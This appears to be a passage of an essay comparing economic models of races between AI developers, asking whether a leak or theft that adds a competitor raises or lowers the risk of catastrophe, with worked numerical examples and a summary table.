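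A lone developer would choose a safer level than two rivals would, but Polborn finds that two is the most dangerous number of players if the prize is worth no more to a player than avoiding the catastrophe. For example, if the prize is worth a tenth as much as avoiding the catastrophe and decisiveness is 3, the chance of catastrophe in the safest equilibrium is 6.7% with two players, 6.1% with three and 2.6% with ten. With many rivals, each player still has as much to lose, because, in Polborn's words, "dead is dead", but a little extra strength is less likely to win the prize.

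One reason to doubt that this holds for AI companies is the condition on the prize. It is easily met when people fear for their lives, but a company might count only the loss of its own business. In Gan's main scenario, the prize is worth three times a lab's existing business. With that ratio and a decisiveness of 1, Polborn's formula gives a risk of 23% with two players, 25% with three and 24% with four, so adding a third player raises the risk.

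The single threshold is also a strong assumption. It fits the fear among physicists in the 1940s that a nuclear explosion might ignite the atmosphere, because either every sufficiently large bomb would do so or none would. But AI systems could fail for separate reasons. If each player's system failed independently and everyone took the same precautions as in the first example, the chance of at least one failure would be 13% with two players and 19% with four, even though each of the four is more careful. Players might choose different precautions if failures were independent, but the example shows that extra chances of failure can outweigh extra care.

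Besides its safest equilibrium, Polborn's model always has one in which every player is completely reckless, because a player gains nothing by keeping its own restrictions if everyone else abandons all of theirs. The model gives a reason to hope that a larger group of rivals would be more careful, provided that they can settle on the safer equilibrium.

### Rivals who respond to each other

These models fix each developer's choice at the start, but real developers can see some of what their rivals do and change course. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, study two firms that can speed up or slow down at any time, while safety knowledge advances at a steady rate. The firms face no danger as long as both their capabilities stay at or below the currently safe level. If the leading firm exceeds it, both risk a disaster that would end their profits. Pacing means advancing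 no faster than safety knowledge does.

Suppose a firm's profits grow at a rate of 2 when it develops at full speed and shrink at a rate of 1 when its rival does, and that safety advances at half of full speed. Both firms' profits then grow at a rate of 1 if they both race and 0.5 if they both pace. Racing together is therefore better for them if it brings a constant hazard below 0.5, and permanent pacing cannot be an equilibrium.

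A firm that slows to half speed while its rival keeps racing gives up half of the growth from its own progress, a loss of 1. It will slow down alone only if the hazard is above 1. When the hazard is between 0.5 and 1, racing and pacing are both equilibria. Both firms would prefer that they both pace, but neither wants to pace alone. When the hazard is above 1, pacing is still an equilibrium, but unconditional racing is not.

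A moderately dangerous technology can therefore do more harm than a very dangerous one, because only the second frightens the firms into slowing down. Total effort is a poor guide to the harm here too. Firms put in more effort when the danger seems tolerable, so a fall in total effort might mean only that the technology now seems more dangerous.

Pacing also depends on what each firm can see. A firm that hides its newest models until release can build a lead before its rival reacts. In the middle range, Fudenberg and Koh find that pacing survives only if this delay is short enough. A secret theft could cause similar trouble, since the leader would not know how far the thief had got. But when one firm is ahead in the pacing equilibrium, it may wait for the other to catch up, and a leak that both firms know about could shorten this wait.

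In Stafford, Trager and Dafoe's *Safety Not Guaranteed*, two states decide whether to use a risky technology before they have learned how to make it safe. If they are only moderately hostile, or the laggard is far behind, the laggard does not use the technology unless it catches up, so a leak that helps it catch up raises the shared risk. But a very hostile laggard that is fairly close behind will cut corners on safety for a chance of winning. If it catches up, it can take less risk, and the shared risk falls.

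This result is the most plausible way for a leak to make a race safer. The laggard must be hostile and already capable enough to be dangerous, and the leak must close most of the remaining gap. A smaller leak could make the race more dangerous by turning a hopeless laggard into a capable one that is still behind. We can learn little from experiments about how often people behave this way, because Fernández Domingos and Han found only weak evidence that falling behind makes players act less safely.

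Rivals can also learn from each other's mistakes. *AI Safety and Competition* (Choi, Jeon and Menicucci, 2026) models two firms that each decide whether to release an AI system now or test it first. Being first wins customers, which can push both into releasing too early. But a firm may wait to see whether its rival's system turns out to be safe, especially if its own tests are unreliable. Competition can then lead to later releases than if the firms acted together, which may reduce their profits but gives everyone else more time.

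A leak could affect this balance by making the two systems more alike. Choi and colleagues find that a rushed release becomes more likely when the safety of one system better predicts the safety of the other. The main benefit of going first is taking customers from a rival that also has a safe product, and similar systems are more likely to both be safe. They are also more likely to both fail, because a developer that copies a leader's methods may copy their flaws.

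### Whether sharing technology could make the race safer

In Gan's model, an ideal form of open source, in which every lab publishes its capability findings immediately, makes racing less dangerous, even though secret leaks are dangerous because they let a rival catch up. All labs work from the same frontier, so none can get ahead, and the prize no longer rewards speed. Each lab's research also moves the whole industry, so a lab that speeds things up faces all of the danger it adds rather than a fraction. The racing hurdle falls from Nr + κ(N − 1)π to r, as it does under a common rule, and the labs slow down to the same pace as under that rule.

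A single leak or theft is far from the ideal case. It usually gives one laggard some of one leader's findings, after a delay, and the laggard publishes nothing in return. Any lab can still get ahead by keeping its next discovery secret. Gan points out that even real open-source releases fall short, because labs hold some research back and foreign rivals can use what they publish. If many leaks made every discovery public within weeks, the race might begin to resemble the ideal case, partly because winners would expect to keep less of the prize.

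Diffusion could also help if it spreads knowledge about safety. Gan's model suggests that labs would race faster when racing is safer, which would undo some of the benefit. If safety research became 25% more productive and labs kept the same speed, the chance of catastrophe would fall from 75% to 63%. But three racing labs would raise the share of computing power they use for capability research from 50% to 61%, so the chance would fall only to 66%. *Safety Not Guaranteed* finds that this kind of response can sometimes cancel the whole benefit of making a technology safer.

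Gan applies the same reasoning to the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement that six AI and chip companies signed in September 2026. The accord commits them to safety controls and outside audits but does not limit how fast they develop AI. In the model, audits can lower the risk but do not slow the race, because each lab still gains as much from speeding up as before.

A leader could instead offer technology in exchange for restraint. Under the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, countries with nuclear weapons agreed to share civilian nuclear technology with countries that promised not to build bombs. A deal like this lets the leader attach conditions and stop sharing if the other side breaks them. If the technology is stolen or leaked, the leader can't attach conditions to it and has less to offer in a deal.

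A new rival could also make the race safer if it is unusually careful. UChicago Harris reports that in the model by Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, a government project that puts safety first can encourage private developers to slow down, as can a company that convincingly commits to caution. Gan is less optimistic about one company acting alone. If one of the three labs slows to the pace of the common rule, the other two cut their research share only from 50% to 35%, and the chance of catastrophe falls from 75% to 57% instead of to 6%. In both models the benefit comes from the developer's caution, and a leak helps a laggard compete without making it more careful.

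Rivalry may even restrain a leader that would otherwise race alone. In the numerical example based on Fudenberg and Koh, two equal firms can agree to pace once the hazard reaches 0.5. A lone firm with the same profits from its own progress would race until the hazard reached 1, because no rival would be reducing its gains. A leak that gave the lone firm an equal rival could therefore make restraint possible at hazards between 0.5 and 1. Restraint would not be certain, because racing is also an equilibrium in that range. The example also assumes that a firm's profits grow with its own progress in the same way whether or not it has a rival.

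### What each model implies for a leak

Suppose that a leak gives one more developer the means to compete. The models disagree about what happens to the risk of catastrophe, mainly because they make different assumptions about where the danger comes from:

| Model | Where the danger comes from | Effect of one more rival on the risk |
|---|---|---|
| Raffle with shared losses | Everyone's effort, added together | Rises, by less each time |
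| Armstrong and colleagues | Corners that the winner cuts | Usually rises; can fall if skill matters a lot and teams know only their own capability |
| Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues | Resources that firms move from safety to speed | Rises if the industry's resources are fixed |
| Gan | Every lab's development, added together | Rises in the cases calculated, even when each lab slows down |
| Polborn | The least restricted technology | Rises from one player to two, then falls if the prize is worth no more than avoiding catastrophe |

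The two-player models cannot show the effect of a third rival, but they do apply to a leak that helps an existing laggard. In *Safety Not Guaranteed*, the effect of such a leak depends on how hostile and how capable the laggard already is. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, it depends on whether the leader can see the laggard's progress. *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025) models two countries that choose between a normal and an accelerated programme, and finds that cooperation becomes more stable when the perceived cost of AGI is greater than the advantage of being first. A leak that shrinks that advantage might therefore help, but one that only brings the two countries level would leave the advantage unchanged.

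I think we should expect, by default, that a leak that turns an outsider into a serious competitor raises the risk of catastrophe. Polborn's opposite result depends on a single shared threshold, and the exception that Armstrong and colleagues found requires rivals who know little about each other. Neither condition fits AI developers well, since they build systems that could fail in different ways and they publish test scores.

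How much the risk rises is much harder to estimate, and total effort may be a poor guide to it. If danger were proportional to effort, the fifth developer in the earlier leak example would raise the danger by only 2.6% after learning some of the leaders' methods. But if the leaders respond to the new rival by skipping enough tests to raise the chance of catastrophe from 10% to 12%, the danger rises by a fifth, and most of that increase would not show up in anyone's spending.
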